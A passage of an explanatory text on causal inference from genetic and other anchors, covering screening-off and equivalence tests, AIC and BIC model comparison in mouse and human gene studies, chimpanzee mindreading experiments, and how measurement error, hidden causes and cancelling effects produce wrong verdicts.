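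A result in the "independent" cell doesn't rule out an effect of M on Y, because A generally improves both predictions in the full model too. Millstein and colleagues' extra condition, that M and Y are associated given A, would help to distinguish the independent model from the full one.

Skipping the first two conditions also causes errors. When Millstein and colleagues simulated traits with no link to the genotype, the decision table falsely classified the relationship as causal or reactive about 7 percent of the time. Checking that A is associated with both traits would remove most of these cases.

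### When a test finds no dependence

The causal verdict relies on one test detecting a correlation and another detecting none, but a test can miss a real correlation because the sample is too small. Suppose the true partial correlation of A and Y given M is 0.10 instead of 0, and the running example's other two correlations are unchanged. If there are no hidden causes, 29 percent of A's effect on Y then bypasses M. A study of 100 mice would have only a 17 percent chance of detecting this partial correlation, so it would usually lead to the same verdict as if all of the effect passed through M.

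That 17 percent is the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a dependence of a given size. Calculating power before collecting data shows whether a null result would be informative. Raising it to 80 percent would take about 784 mice. If a study had enough power to detect any partial correlation large enough to matter and found none, that is some evidence that M screens off A from Y.

Equivalence tests give more direct evidence. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the conclusion on a nonsignificant result. Lakens recommends choosing bounds around zero, such as −0.1 and 0.1, within which an effect would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out effects at or beyond each bound. With f(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], as in Fisher's test, a partial correlation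 r given one variable passes at the 5 percent level if

√(n − 4) × [f(r) − f(−0.1)] ≥ 1.645 and √(n − 4) × [f(r) − f(0.1)] ≤ −1.645.

Running this alongside the usual test gives four possible outcomes:

| Significantly different from zero? | Significantly within the bounds? | Conclusion about A and Y given M |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Any remaining link is too small to matter |
| Yes | Yes | A link remains but is too small to matter |
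| Yes | No | A link remains and may be large enough to matter |
| No | No | Undetermined |

The four-condition table treats the first and last rows alike. With 100 mice and an observed partial correlation of exactly 0, the true value could still be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.17, so the result is undetermined for bounds of ±0.1. A study that observed exactly 0 would need 273 mice to pass. If the true value is 0, a study would need about 855 mice for an 80 percent chance of passing.

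Choosing the bounds takes judgement, and wide bounds make the test easy to pass. When there is no theoretical basis for choosing them, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. For a causal claim, it seems better to decide how much of A's effect could bypass M without changing the conclusion, then calculate the corresponding partial correlation. Campbell (2020) provides equivalent procedures for regression coefficients, which are often easier to interpret.

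Millstein and colleagues use the independent model to set the comparison instead of choosing a bound. They estimate A's effect on M and shuffle the leftover variation in M among the animals. The resulting artificial M still depends on A but has no other link to Y, like a by-product of A. They measure how much adding A improves a prediction of Y from the artificial M, and repeat this with many shuffles. The real M passes if adding A improves the prediction significantly less than it does with the artificial versions. They use this test for condition 4 and take the largest p-value from the four conditions as the result for the whole rule.

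In the running example, an artificial M would leave a partial correlation of about 0.24 between A and Y, while the real M would leave 0. With this comparison, a small sample makes the causal verdict harder to reach. However, M can pass even if much of A's effect bypasses it. This fits Millstein and colleagues' definition of a cause, which requires M to determine only some of the variance in Y, but it is a weaker result than M screening off A from Y.

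### Encoding and decoding models

Neuroscientists run the same kind of test, often without calling it a test of independence. An *encoding* model predicts each feature of brain activity from the experimental condition, such as which picture someone saw. A *decoding* model predicts the condition from all the features together. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) work out which causal conclusions each type of model supports.

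A feature is relevant in encoding if it varies with the condition, meaning that the two are dependent in the ordinary sense. It is relevant in decoding if removing it would make the best possible decoder less accurate, meaning that the feature and the condition are dependent given all the other features. The conclusions also depend on whether the condition is a stimulus or a response. A stimulus precedes the brain activity and researchers can randomize it, so it plays the part of A. A response, such as a movement of the left or right hand, follows the brain activity and plays the part of Y.

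| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect | May or may not be a cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Not an effect, and provides no context | Not a cause, and provides no context |

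"Direct" here means that the effect doesn't pass through any other *measured* feature. An encoding model alone can show whether a feature is an effect of a randomized stimulus, but for a response it can only rule out a feature as a cause. A decoding model alone never establishes a feature's causal role. All the rules assume faithfulness, the Markov condition, and correct results from every independence test.

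In the third row, the decoder relies on a feature that has nothing to do with the condition because that feature helps cancel noise in another. Suppose a stimulus S is 0 or 1 equally often, and one brain feature is X₁ = S + X₂, where X₂ is background activity that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. X₂ alone is useless for guessing S. X₁ alone gives the right answer 69 percent of the time, because the background often hides the stimulus. But X₁ − X₂ equals S exactly, so a decoder with both features is always right, and X₂ gets a large weight in it. This is the common-effect pattern, S → X₁ ← X₂.

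Other researchers had called such features confounds. Weichwald and colleagues prefer the term "brain state context", because the features can be informative in their own right. An earlier study found that fast gamma oscillations fitted this pattern and, assuming it had measured every relevant cause, inferred that these oscillations influence the sensorimotor rhythm.

A decoder can also leave out real effects and real causes. In the chain S → X₁ → X₂, the stimulus S affects X₂, but X₂ adds nothing once the decoder has X₁. In the chain X₂ → X₁ → R, X₂ is a cause of the response R, but the decoder doesn't need it once it has X₁. In X₂ → X₁ ← H → R, where a hidden factor H drives both X₁ and the response, the decoder benefits from both X₁ and X₂ although neither causes the response.

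Combining the two kinds of model helps, but without an anchor it can't show which feature is a cause. Weichwald and colleagues discuss the claim that the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, improves memory by changing activity in the hippocampus. If so, amygdala activity should be associated with memory and become independent of it given hippocampal activity. But the same pattern would appear if the hippocampus influenced both the amygdala and memory, so the tests could show only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory.

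Weichwald and colleagues tried the rules on recordings from 17 men whom they told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They measured the strength of the alpha rhythm (8 to 14 cycles per second) in six sources in the brain. All six varied with the instruction. To test relevance in decoding, they shuffled one source at a time and checked whether a classifier became less accurate. It did so only for two sources, one in sensorimotor areas and one in visual areas. By the rules, the instruction affects at least one of these two directly and the other four only indirectly.

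The evidence for the indirect effects is rather weak because it consists of four null results. Weichwald and colleagues accepted independence whenever the group-level p-value exceeded 0.10, and the four values ranged from 0.13 to 0.79. The classifiers were right between 53 and 84 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent, so some could easily have missed a source that carried additional information. Weichwald and colleagues acknowledge that they treat a lack of evidence against independence as evidence for it, and that more data or a more powerful test could change their conclusions.

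## Comparing causal models with AIC and BIC

*Novel integrative genomics strategies to identify genes for complex traits* (Schadt, 2006) uses three strains of obese mice to illustrate the causal, reactive and independent models. In *ob/ob* mice, a lack of the hormone leptin causes the obesity (causal). In *db/db* mice, the obesity raises leptin levels (reactive). In *Ay* mice, a single mutation lowers the level of RNA for a dark pigment and separately causes obesity (independent).

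For most genes whose activity correlates with body fat, nobody knows in advance which model is right. Screening-off tests examine one independence at a time and can end in "no call". In 2005, Schadt and colleagues proposed fitting each model to the same data and choosing the one with the lowest AIC.

### Scoring the running example

Take the running example again, with the same correlations (0.6 between A and M, 0.5 between M and Y, and 0.30 between A and Y) but with 200 mice. The likelihood of a whole model is the probability it gives to every mouse's A, M and Y together. Each model splits this joint probability into different factors:

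- Causal: P(A) P(M | A) P(Y | M)
- Reactive: P(A) P(Y | A) P(M | Y)
- Independent: P(A) P(M | A) P(Y | A)
- Full: P(A) P(M | A) P(Y | A, M)

If the relations are linear and the noise is normal, each factor after P(A) is an ordinary regression. Its maximized likelihood depends only on the number of mice and on s², the variance that the regression leaves unexplained:

ln L = −(n/2) × [ln(2πs²) + 1]

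P(A) is the same in all four models, so it cancels. Adding up the other two factors and applying AIC = 2k − 2 ln L gives

AIC = n ln(s₁² × s₂²) + 2k + constant,

where the constant is also the same for every model. Among models with equal k, the best is therefore the one with the smallest product of unexplained variances.

In the causal model, predicting M from A leaves 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of M's variance unexplained, and predicting Y from M leaves 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 of Y's. Each of the two regressions has an intercept, a slope and a noise variance, so k = 6. The full model has one more slope, so k = 7.

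| Model | Unexplained variances | k | AIC | Distance from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | M from A: 0.64; Y from M: 0.75 | 6 | 1000.4 | 0 |
| Full | M from A: 0.64; Y from A and M: 0.75 | 7 | 1002.4 | 2.0 |
| Independent | M from A: 0.64; Y from A: 0.91 | 6 | 1039.0 | 38.7 |
| Reactive | Y from A: 0.91; M from Y: 0.75 | 6 | 1070.8 | 70.4 |

The causal and independent models both predict M from A, so they differ only in how they predict Y. The causal model scores better than the independent model by 200 ln(0.91/0.75) = 38.7, and better than the reactive model by 200 ln(0.91/0.64) = 70.4. The full model fits exactly as well as the causal one, since A adds nothing to the prediction of Y from M, but AIC adds a penalty of 2 for the unused slope.

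With 2,000 mice and the same correlations, the independent model's AIC would be 387 higher than the causal model's and the reactive model's 704 higher, but the full model's would still be only 2 higher. The full model can never fit worse than the causal model, so the causal model's advantage over it can't exceed the penalty for the extra parameter.

### Obesity genes in mice

Derry and colleagues applied the method to their 360 mice. They scanned the genome for places where DNA variation was linked to both a gene's activity and a bodily trait. Where the two signals overlapped, they used the genetic marker halfway between the peaks as the anchor, fitted the models and recorded which had the lowest AIC.

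Schadt's "independent" model, like Zhu and colleagues', is equivalent to the full model. The method gives each of the three genotypes its own mean, so a direct effect of A on Y takes two coefficients instead of one. The causal model can therefore beat the full model only narrowly, by at most 4 AIC points, however many mice the study has.

The 2005 study looked for genes that drive obesity in a cross between two inbred mouse strains. Schadt and colleagues tested three of the genes that the method strongly supported as causal, *Zfp90*, *C3ar1* and *Tgfbr2*, and confirmed all three in mice engineered to lack the gene or carry an added copy. The method had found these genes because DNA variants elsewhere in the genome changed their activity, so it can detect causes that a search for mutated genes would miss. The group later reported that eight of the nine predicted genes they tested changed obesity-related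 traits when altered.

Derry and colleagues checked three more genes by removing them and putting the mice on a high-fat diet for nine weeks:

- Males without *Rgs2* gained 67 percent in weight, compared with 86 percent for their normal littermates.
- Females without *Emr1* ended with 22 percent body fat instead of 32 percent.
- Males without *Akr1b8* ended with 42 percent body fat instead of 36 percent.

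All three differences were in the predicted direction, but each gene's effect on body fat percentage was clear in only one sex. Removing *Emr1* did not change body weight, although the method had also classified that gene as a cause of weight.

This is a good record, but it doesn't show how much the scores contributed, because the researchers altered only genes classified as causal. If removing genes classified as reactive or independent changed body fat just as often, the choice of model would have added nothing.

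### Why a parameter costs 2

The penalty in AIC corrects for overfitting. *The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton 2021) explains overfitting with a coin. Suppose 100 tosses of a fair coin give 57 heads. A model with no free parameters sets the chance of heads at 0.5. A model with one free parameter sets it at 0.57, which raises the log-likelihood of these tosses by 0.98. But on new sets of 100 tosses, the log-likelihood is on average 0.99 lower with 0.57 than with 0.5.

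On average, fitting a parameter raises the log-likelihood by half a unit on the data used to fit it and lowers it by half a unit on new data. The log-likelihood therefore overstates how well a fitted model will predict by about one unit per parameter. AIC multiplies the log-likelihood by −2, so it corrects for this by adding 2 for each parameter.

With 100 tosses, AIC selects the fair-coin model if there are between 43 and 57 heads. A fair coin gives a count outside that range about 13 percent of the time, and AIC then wrongly selects the model with a fitted chance of heads. In large samples, the improvement in 2 ln L from adding one needless parameter (the likelihood-ratio statistic Λ) exceeds 2 with a probability of 0.157. AIC therefore selects the model with the needless parameter about 16 percent of the time, and collecting more data doesn't lower this rate.

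The full model's 2 ln L is higher than the causal model's by −n ln(1 − r²), where r is the partial correlation between A and Y given M. The full model has the lower AIC when this difference exceeds 2, which with 200 mice happens when r is beyond about ±0.10. Choosing between the two models by AIC therefore amounts to testing whether M screens off A from Y at a significance level of 16 percent instead of the usual 5.

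BIC, which comes from a Bayesian analysis of model choice, adds a penalty of ln n for each parameter. With 200 mice the penalty is 5.3, and a model with a needless parameter scores better than the model without it only 2 percent of the time. With 10,000 mice the penalty is 9.2, and the rate falls to 0.2 percent. But BIC also misses more real effects than AIC does. If the true partial correlation is 0.10, a study of 200 mice has about an even chance of choosing the full model by AIC and less than a one-in-five chance by BIC. AIC therefore seems safer when the main worry is wrongly concluding that all of A's effect passes through M.

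Both AIC and BIC favour the causal model over the full one when data are scarce. With 20 mice, the partial correlation would have to exceed 0.31 for the full model to have the better AIC. A small study in which the causal model scores better has the same weakness as one that relies on a nonsignificant test, because either may have too little data to detect a real effect.

### Akaike weights

AIC differences are easier to read as *Akaike weights*. If Δᵢ is model i's distance from the best score, its weight is

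wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/2).

In the running example, the causal model gets 73 percent of the weight, the full model 27 percent, the independent model about three parts in a billion, and the reactive model even less.

These weights add up to 1 even if every model in the set is wrong, so they can't be read as the probabilities that each model is true. The full model's AIC is never more than 2 above the causal model's, so the full model always gets at least 27 percent of the two models' combined weight, even with unlimited data from a system in which the causal model is exactly right. The AIC differences also vary from sample to sample, so some researchers add significance tests for the choice of model.

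### Scores are comparable only for the same variables and data

A single AIC value means little. Recording body fat in grams instead of kilograms raises the AIC by 2,763 for 200 mice, although the model fits equally well. The probability is spread over a range a thousand times as wide, so the density at each observed value is lower. Dropping ten mice with a missing measurement lowers the AIC by about 49. In the running example, a model of A and Y alone would have an AIC of 555, compared with 1000.4 for the causal model, because it doesn't include M.

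Two scores can be compared only if both models assign probabilities to the same variables, in the same units, for the same observations. The models in the running example all do this. They factor the joint probability of all three variables, A, M and Y, in different ways.

Researchers sometimes have several candidate predictors of Y and score each one separately. These scores satisfy the rule, since every model predicts the same Y, but they don't rank causal graphs. Suppose the reactive model is true, with correlations of 0.5 between A and Y, 0.6 between Y and M, and 0.3 between A and M. With 200 mice, the regression of Y on M beats the regression of Y on A by 200 ln(0.75/0.64) = 31.7, even though M is only a by-product of Y.

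Scoring the whole models gives the right answer. The reactive model now beats the causal one by 38.7 and the independent one by 70.4. The separate regressions don't show this because the evidence about direction comes from how A relates to both M and Y, and neither regression includes all three. Likewise, a language model's confidence could be the best single predictor of whether it abstains from answering without causing it to abstain.

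### C-reactive protein and gene activity

C-reactive protein (CRP) increases in the blood with infection and inflammation. Lepik, Annilo and colleagues (2017), in *C-reactive protein upregulates the whole blood expression of CD59*, wanted to know whether CRP changes the activity of genes in blood cells or the genes change CRP. In 491 people from the Estonian Biobank, they found 1,614 genes whose activity correlated with CRP. For 470 of these, they found at least one nearby DNA variant associated with the gene's activity. This gave 536 triplets of a variant (A), a gene's activity (M) and the CRP level (Y).

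They chose each variant for its link to the gene, not to CRP, so they needed a model in which the variant and CRP are unrelated. Their "colliding" model, A → M ← Y, is the common-effect pattern, in which the variant and CRP both influence the gene's activity. They compared it with the causal model, the reactive model and an "independent" model that, like Schadt's, is equivalent to the full model.

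| Outcome | Triplets |
|---|---|
| Causal and colliding models less than 2 apart | 283 |
| Colliding model best | 163 |
| Causal model best | 81 |
| "Independent" (full) model best | 9 |
| Reactive model best | 0 |

More than half of the triplets were undecided. The reactive model never won, because of how Lepik and colleagues chose the variants. In that model the variant affects the gene only through CRP, so the variant would be linked more strongly to CRP than to the gene.

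For their main candidates, they required an AIC difference of at least 10 between the causal and colliding models. At a difference of 10, the model with the higher AIC has a relative likelihood of exp(−5), or 0.7 percent. Only ten triplets met this threshold, one causal and nine colliding. But the threshold only compares those two models with each other. Both are special cases of the full model, so neither can have an AIC more than 2 below the full model's.

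The colliding model also has an alternative that no score can rule out, A → M ← H → Y, in which a hidden factor H influences both the gene and CRP. In this model too, the variant and CRP are independent overall but dependent given the gene's activity, even though CRP has no effect on the gene.

Lepik and colleagues therefore used new anchors, in a method called Mendelian randomization. A large earlier study had identified variants associated with CRP. If CRP affects a gene's activity, these variants should be associated with that activity too. Using 16 of them, they found clear evidence of this for only one of the nine genes, *CD59*, with a p-value of 0.0012, which would be significant even after correcting for nine tests. The other eight p-values ranged from 0.06 to 0.83. *C3AR1*, which had the largest AIC difference at 23.0, was among those eight, while *CD59* had a difference of 15.4.

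The only causal candidate, *FADS2*, also lacked confirmation. If its activity affects CRP, the variant near it should be associated with CRP, but the association was not significant in the earlier study of more than 80,000 people (p = 0.10).

As a last step, Lepik and colleagues intervened by adding CRP to blood cells from two donors. After 48 hours, the cells had more CD59 protein on their surface. The effect grew with the dose and levelled off at 12.5 micrograms per millilitre. Sodium azide, a common additive that had cast doubt on earlier experiments with CRP, did not produce the effect on its own.

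The 536 comparisons led to one confirmed effect. The eight other colliding candidates may still be real, since Lepik and colleagues calculate that their follow-up had less than a 20 percent chance of detecting a modest effect. Still, an AIC difference of 10 or more was far from sufficient to establish an effect here. The scores were most useful for choosing which genes to study further.

### What a low AIC licenses

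Philosophers have argued about what one can conclude from a low AIC. Forster and Sober (1994) introduced Akaike's work to the philosophy of science in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*. They presented AIC as an estimate of a model's *predictive accuracy*, or how well the model will predict new data after its parameters are fitted to old data. On this view, scientists have a reason to prefer simpler models whatever their tastes, and whether or not they believe nature is simple.

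In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober concludes that AIC fits an instrumentalist view of science, in which models are tools for prediction. A model known to be false can have better expected predictive accuracy than one known to be true. Suppose a little of A's effect on Y bypasses M, leaving a true partial correlation of 0.05. The causal model is then false and the full model true. But with fewer than about 400 mice, the causal model will on average better predict Y in new mice, because estimating the extra slope adds more error than omitting it.

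Norton thinks that Forster and Sober drew too broad a lesson from AIC when they extended it to cases such as the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy. AIC solves the narrower problem of finding a pattern under random noise. Its derivation assumes a large sample and, most importantly, that the true system is among those the model allows, but it doesn't assume that the world is simple. In Norton's view, the penalty is just the correction for overfitting that follows from these assumptions, and people add the interpretation that it rewards simplicity afterwards.

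Norton also shows how easily one can understate a model's parameter count. If a researcher fixes one parameter of a two-parameter model at its best-fitting value and presents the result as a one-parameter model, the predictions stay the same but the AIC falls by 2. A search can have a similar effect unintentionally. Someone who tries thousands of genes as M and reports the best one has used the data to choose the gene, but k doesn't include that choice.

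The two sides also disagree about the purpose of AIC. Norton argues that treating predictive accuracy as the goal "undersells the criterion", because if the true system is among those the model allows, it will perform best on average. But this assumption can't hold for every model in a typical comparison. The causal, reactive and independent models are conflicting accounts of the data, so outside special cases at most one of them contains the truth. Norton acknowledges this difficulty, which makes the predictive reading easier to apply to such comparisons than Norton's.

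Neither reading is enough to answer causal questions. AIC estimates how accurately a model predicts data from new mice in the same population, not from mice whose gene activity someone has altered. The truth Norton has in mind is the true probability distribution, which several causal graphs can share, as those under the full model do. A low AIC therefore supports a causal conclusion only when combined with what researchers already know about the anchor and about hidden causes.

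### Testing for an intervening variable nobody can observe

So far, M has been something researchers can measure, but psychologists often ask about variables they can't observe, such as beliefs. In *Black box inference*, Sober (1998) proposes an empirical test for whether such a variable lies between an observed cause and its observed effects, and applies it to a conditioning experiment and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

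With one stimulus S and one response R, the data can't distinguish S → R from S → I → R, where I is an unobserved variable, because both models can produce exactly the same frequencies. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, explains why a second response may help. If S leads to the responses R₁ and R₂ by separate routes, S screens them off from each other, but if both routes pass through I, and I varies while S stays the same, the responses remain correlated.

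Sober's later example builds on two experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues (2006), which Andrews describes in *Snipping or Editing?* (2016). In one, chimpanzees could steal food through either an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and in the other, through either a quiet or a noisy trapdoor. They overwhelmingly chose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. A chimpanzee might do this because it thinks about what its competitor can see and hear, or because it has learned two unrelated rules, that stealing works out of sight and that it works in silence. Sober suggests giving the same chimpanzees both tasks close together and checking whether success in one predicts success in the other.

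Suppose the chimpanzees choose well 80 percent of the time in each task. With two unrelated rules, they should choose well in both tasks in 64 of 100 pairs of trials. Now suppose instead that they consider what the competitor might notice in 60 of the 100 pairs and then always choose well, while in the other 40 they choose at random. They still succeed 80 percent of the time in each task, but they choose well in both tasks in 70 pairs:

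| | Both choices good | Only one good | Neither good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated rules | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| One shared state | 70 | 20 | 10 |

If the observed counts matched the second row, with the 20 single successes split evenly between the tasks, AIC would favour a model that links the two choices over one that doesn't, by about 10 points. This would be good evidence that something besides the experimental set-up connects the choices, but that something wouldn't have to be a belief about the competitor's mind. If some chimpanzees are more cautious than others, pooling their results would produce the same kind of correlation.

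Andrews's deeper objection is that a chimpanzee that only reads behaviour could also have a single concept that covers both tasks, such as *detection*. It might have learned that it gets food when it is hidden or silent, and so try to avoid detection in general, without any idea that others see or hear. Its choices in the two tasks would then be correlated too. The test would settle the matter for researchers who accept any unifying variable of this kind as mindreading, but not for those who require a concept of mental states.

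Sober also applies AIC to earlier experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee tended to take food that a dominant one couldn't see or hadn't seen being hidden. One model explains the results with a single kind of belief, about whether the dominant chimpanzee saw the food, and needs two probabilities. Another uses separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present, and needs six. The second model has to improve 2 ln L by more than 8 to score better. AIC may therefore favour the first model, which attributes beliefs about another's mind, even though many psychologists consider such explanations less cautious.

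The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck objects that model selection reveals the advantages of using a model with intervening variables but doesn't test whether those variables exist. Suppose the chimpanzees have three unrelated rules that happen to be equally strong. The model with six probabilities is then the accurate description of their minds, but its four extra parameters only fit noise. They improve 2 ln L by 4 on average, while AIC's penalty for them is 8, so AIC will tend to favour the model with a single shared belief, which the chimpanzees don't have. This is consistent with Sober's instrumentalism, since the simpler model would predict better, but it is a poor basis for deciding what chimpanzees think.

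Sober's two approaches also need different assumptions. To estimate the probabilities in the AIC comparison, Sober assumes that the physical set-up completely determines what the chimpanzee believes. If that were true in the two-task experiment, the shared belief would never vary while the set-up stayed the same. The set-up would then screen off one choice from the other even in a chimpanzee that reads minds, so the test would wrongly count against mindreading.

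## Wrong verdicts and how to detect them

In the running example, we have so far assumed that researchers measure the gene's activity (M) exactly and that nothing hidden affects both M and body fat (Y). When either assumption fails, screening-off tests and AIC can reject a true cause or accept a by-product, and a larger sample often makes the mistake more likely.

### Measurement error

The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the true value and not from noise. If M has a reliability of 0.7, its correlations with A and Y shrink by a factor of √0.7, to 0.50 and 0.42. The correlation between A and Y stays at 0.30, because a noisy instrument doesn't change the mice. The partial correlation of A and Y given the measured M is therefore

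(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.42) / √[(1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.42²)] = 0.115

instead of 0. With 200 mice, z is about 1.6, which isn't significant. With 1,000 mice, z is about 3.6, and the test rejects the causal model even though it is true. Hemani, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data*, derive the general formula. After subtracting what the measured M predicts, the rest of Y keeps a share of its covariance with A equal to 1 minus the reliability, here 30 percent. So even a little noise in M will eventually lead to a rejection.

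More noise also changes which of the three simple models has the lowest AIC:

| Reliability of M | r(A,M) | r(M,Y) | Partial correlation of A and Y given M | Best of the causal, reactive and independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | Causal |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.11 | Causal |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | Causal and independent tie |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.26 | Independent |

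By the rule in *The trouble with triples*, the winning model in the last column is the one with no arrow between the two variables whose measured correlation is weakest. When reliability is below 0.36, the measured correlation between M and Y falls below 0.30, so the independent model scores better than the true causal one.

Measurement noise in Y can make a by-product look like a cause. Suppose the reactive model is true, with correlations of 0.5 between A and Y, 0.6 between Y and M, and 0.30 between A and M. If researchers measure M exactly but Y with a reliability below 0.36, the measured correlation between A and Y will be the weakest of the three, and the comparison will favor the causal model.

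*The trouble with triples* also simulated 100,000 data sets from each simple model, with varying noise in all three variables, and compared the models with a Bayesian score. The right model scored best 62 percent of the time with 200 observations, and never more than 65 percent of the time with up to 5,000. When the full model and some others were added to the comparison, a wrong simple model scored best about 18 percent of the time at 200 observations, down from 38 percent, but the right one also fell to 41 percent. With 5,000 observations, the full model scored best up to 88 percent of the time.

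One remedy is to work out how noisy the measurements would have to be for each simple model to be true. With measured correlations of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.30, the answers are:

| If the true model is | The noisy variable is | Its reliability must be |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | M | 0.50 × 0.42 / 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Independent | A | 0.50 × 0.30 / 0.42 = 0.36 |
| Reactive | Y | 0.42 × 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.25 |

Genotyping is usually far more accurate than 0.36, and a decent measure of body fat should be more accurate than 0.25, so the causal model is the most plausible of the three, although the full model would fit without any noise.

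Better still, researchers can measure M twice in each mouse. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two readings equals the reliability. Dividing M's correlations by √0.7 then restores them to 0.6 and 0.5, and the partial correlation returns to 0. Averaging four readings per mouse would raise the reliability to 0.90 and reduce the spurious partial correlation to 0.04. The same reasoning applies to a probe, which gives a noisy reading of a network's internal state.

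Hemani and colleagues propose a test of causal direction that doesn't hold M constant. It assumes that A affects one of the two traits only through the other, and identifies the cause as the trait that correlates more strongly with A. In the running example, this gives the right direction as long as M's reliability is above 0.25. But the test can't detect the independent model, and unequal measurement noise can reverse the inferred direction. Hemani and colleagues applied it to 458 pairs of a gene's activity and its DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the DNA. Methylation was more often the apparent cause if both measurements were equally noisy, but the result was very sensitive to that assumption.

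A precisely measured variable with no causal role can also be mistaken for the true mediator. In mouse livers, *The trouble with triples* tested whether the protein NAXD carries the effect of a region of chromosome 8 on another protein, TUBG1. Among the three simple models, the causal one received a probability of 98 percent. But the same region also affects TUBGCP3, which forms a complex with TUBG1 and is a much more plausible mediator. In a separate comparison, the causal model for TUBGCP3 received 93 percent. Both probabilities could be high because each comparison left out the other candidate. *Mediation Analysis Demonstrates That Trans-eQTLs Are Often Explained by Cis-Mediation* describes the general problem that a variable merely correlated with the true mediator can account for part of the link between A and Y. Researchers should therefore compare all the candidates near the anchor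 before naming one as the cause.

### A hidden cause of M and Y

Suppose a hidden variable H, such as how much each mouse eats, affects both M and Y:

- M = 0.6A + 0.6H + noise
- Y = 0.5M + 0.4H + noise

Every variable has variance 1, and A is independent of H because it is randomized. The correlation between A and Y is still 0.30, but the correlation between M and Y rises to 0.74, so the partial correlation of A and Y given M is −0.27. With 100 mice, z is −2.7, so M fails the screening-off test even though A affects Y only through M.

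This happens because M is a common effect of A and H. Among mice with the same M, those with a high A tend to have a low H, and a low H means less body fat. Holding M constant therefore creates a negative link between A and Y.

Noise in M leaves the partial correlation between A and Y given M with the same sign as their overall correlation, so noise alone can't explain a reversed sign. A hidden cause that raises both M and Y can reverse the sign if M also raises Y. If the hidden cause instead raises one and lowers the other, the sign stays the same, and the result looks like noise in M or a direct effect of A.

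Wang and Michoel (2017), in *Efficient and accurate causal inference with hidden confounders from genome-transcriptome variation data*, simulated networks of 1,000 genes and found that adding a screening-off test made predictions of which genes affect each other less accurate. The loss grew with the sample size. Among true effects where another gene influenced both members of the pair, 92 percent (651 of 706) fell outside the top 1 percent of predictions. But 86 percent of the true effects without such a common cause also fell outside it, so hidden causes can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Michoel also blame measurement error and the difficulty of detecting A's indirect effect on Y.

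Their replacement drops the requirement that M screen off A from Y. It combines a test of whether A is linked to Y, a test of whether M and Y are correlated beyond what A explains, and a more sensitive test for weak effects. This reduced the two figures from 92 and 86 percent to 55 and 45 percent. However, a by-product can pass if A affects M and Y separately and a hidden cause also links M and Y. The replacement is therefore most suitable when researchers have good reason to think that A can affect Y only through M. The instrumental-variable estimate needs the same assumption. In the example above, it gives 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5, M's true effect, despite the hidden cause.

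### Effects that cancel

In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) recount an example from Hesslow (1976). Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects are equally large, women who take the pill get thrombosis exactly as often as women who don't. Researchers can't detect the cancellation from data on these three variables alone, because the same data fit a graph in which the pill and thrombosis are unrelated causes of pregnancy. In this case, they could reject that graph on medical grounds.

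Some cancellations appear only when a variable is held constant, so ordinary correlations don't reveal them. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) gives the formulas for a linear model with equal noise in each variable. Suppose A raises M by 0.3 and Y by 0.5, and M raises Y by 0.6. Because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, A and M are independent given Y. The data then fit the reactive model perfectly, although M is a cause of Y.

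The opposite mistake is also possible. Consider this model, again with every variable scaled to variance 1:

- M = 0.6A + 0.64H + noise
- Y = 0.3A + 0.5H + noise

M has no effect on Y here, yet the three correlations (0.6, 0.5 and 0.30) are exactly those of the running example. A's direct effect on Y cancels the negative association between A and Y that comes from holding M constant. If the noise is normal, no test or score can distinguish this model from the causal one, however many mice the study has. The instrumental-variable estimate is 0.5, although the true effect is 0. Only an intervention on M, or knowledge from outside the data, would show that M is a by-product.

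Marx and colleagues cite a proof that exact cancellation has probability zero in linear models if the sizes of the effects vary freely, but near-cancellation is enough to hide an effect in a finite sample. If A's direct effect in this model were anywhere between about 0.07 and 0.49 instead of 0.3, the partial correlation would still typically be too small for a study of 100 mice to detect.

Evolved and engineered systems often contain compensating pathways that keep something stable, so cancellation isn't always a coincidence, as Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) point out in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*. For example, one gene might affect a second directly, while a third gene responds in a way that offsets the change. Switching off the first gene alone would then leave the second gene's activity unchanged. Mazaheri and colleagues propose intervening on several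 variables at once. If researchers fix the third gene's activity and then switch off the first, the direct effect appears. They prove that enough joint interventions can recover the causal graph despite cancellations, provided there are no hidden common causes.

### The causal inference test

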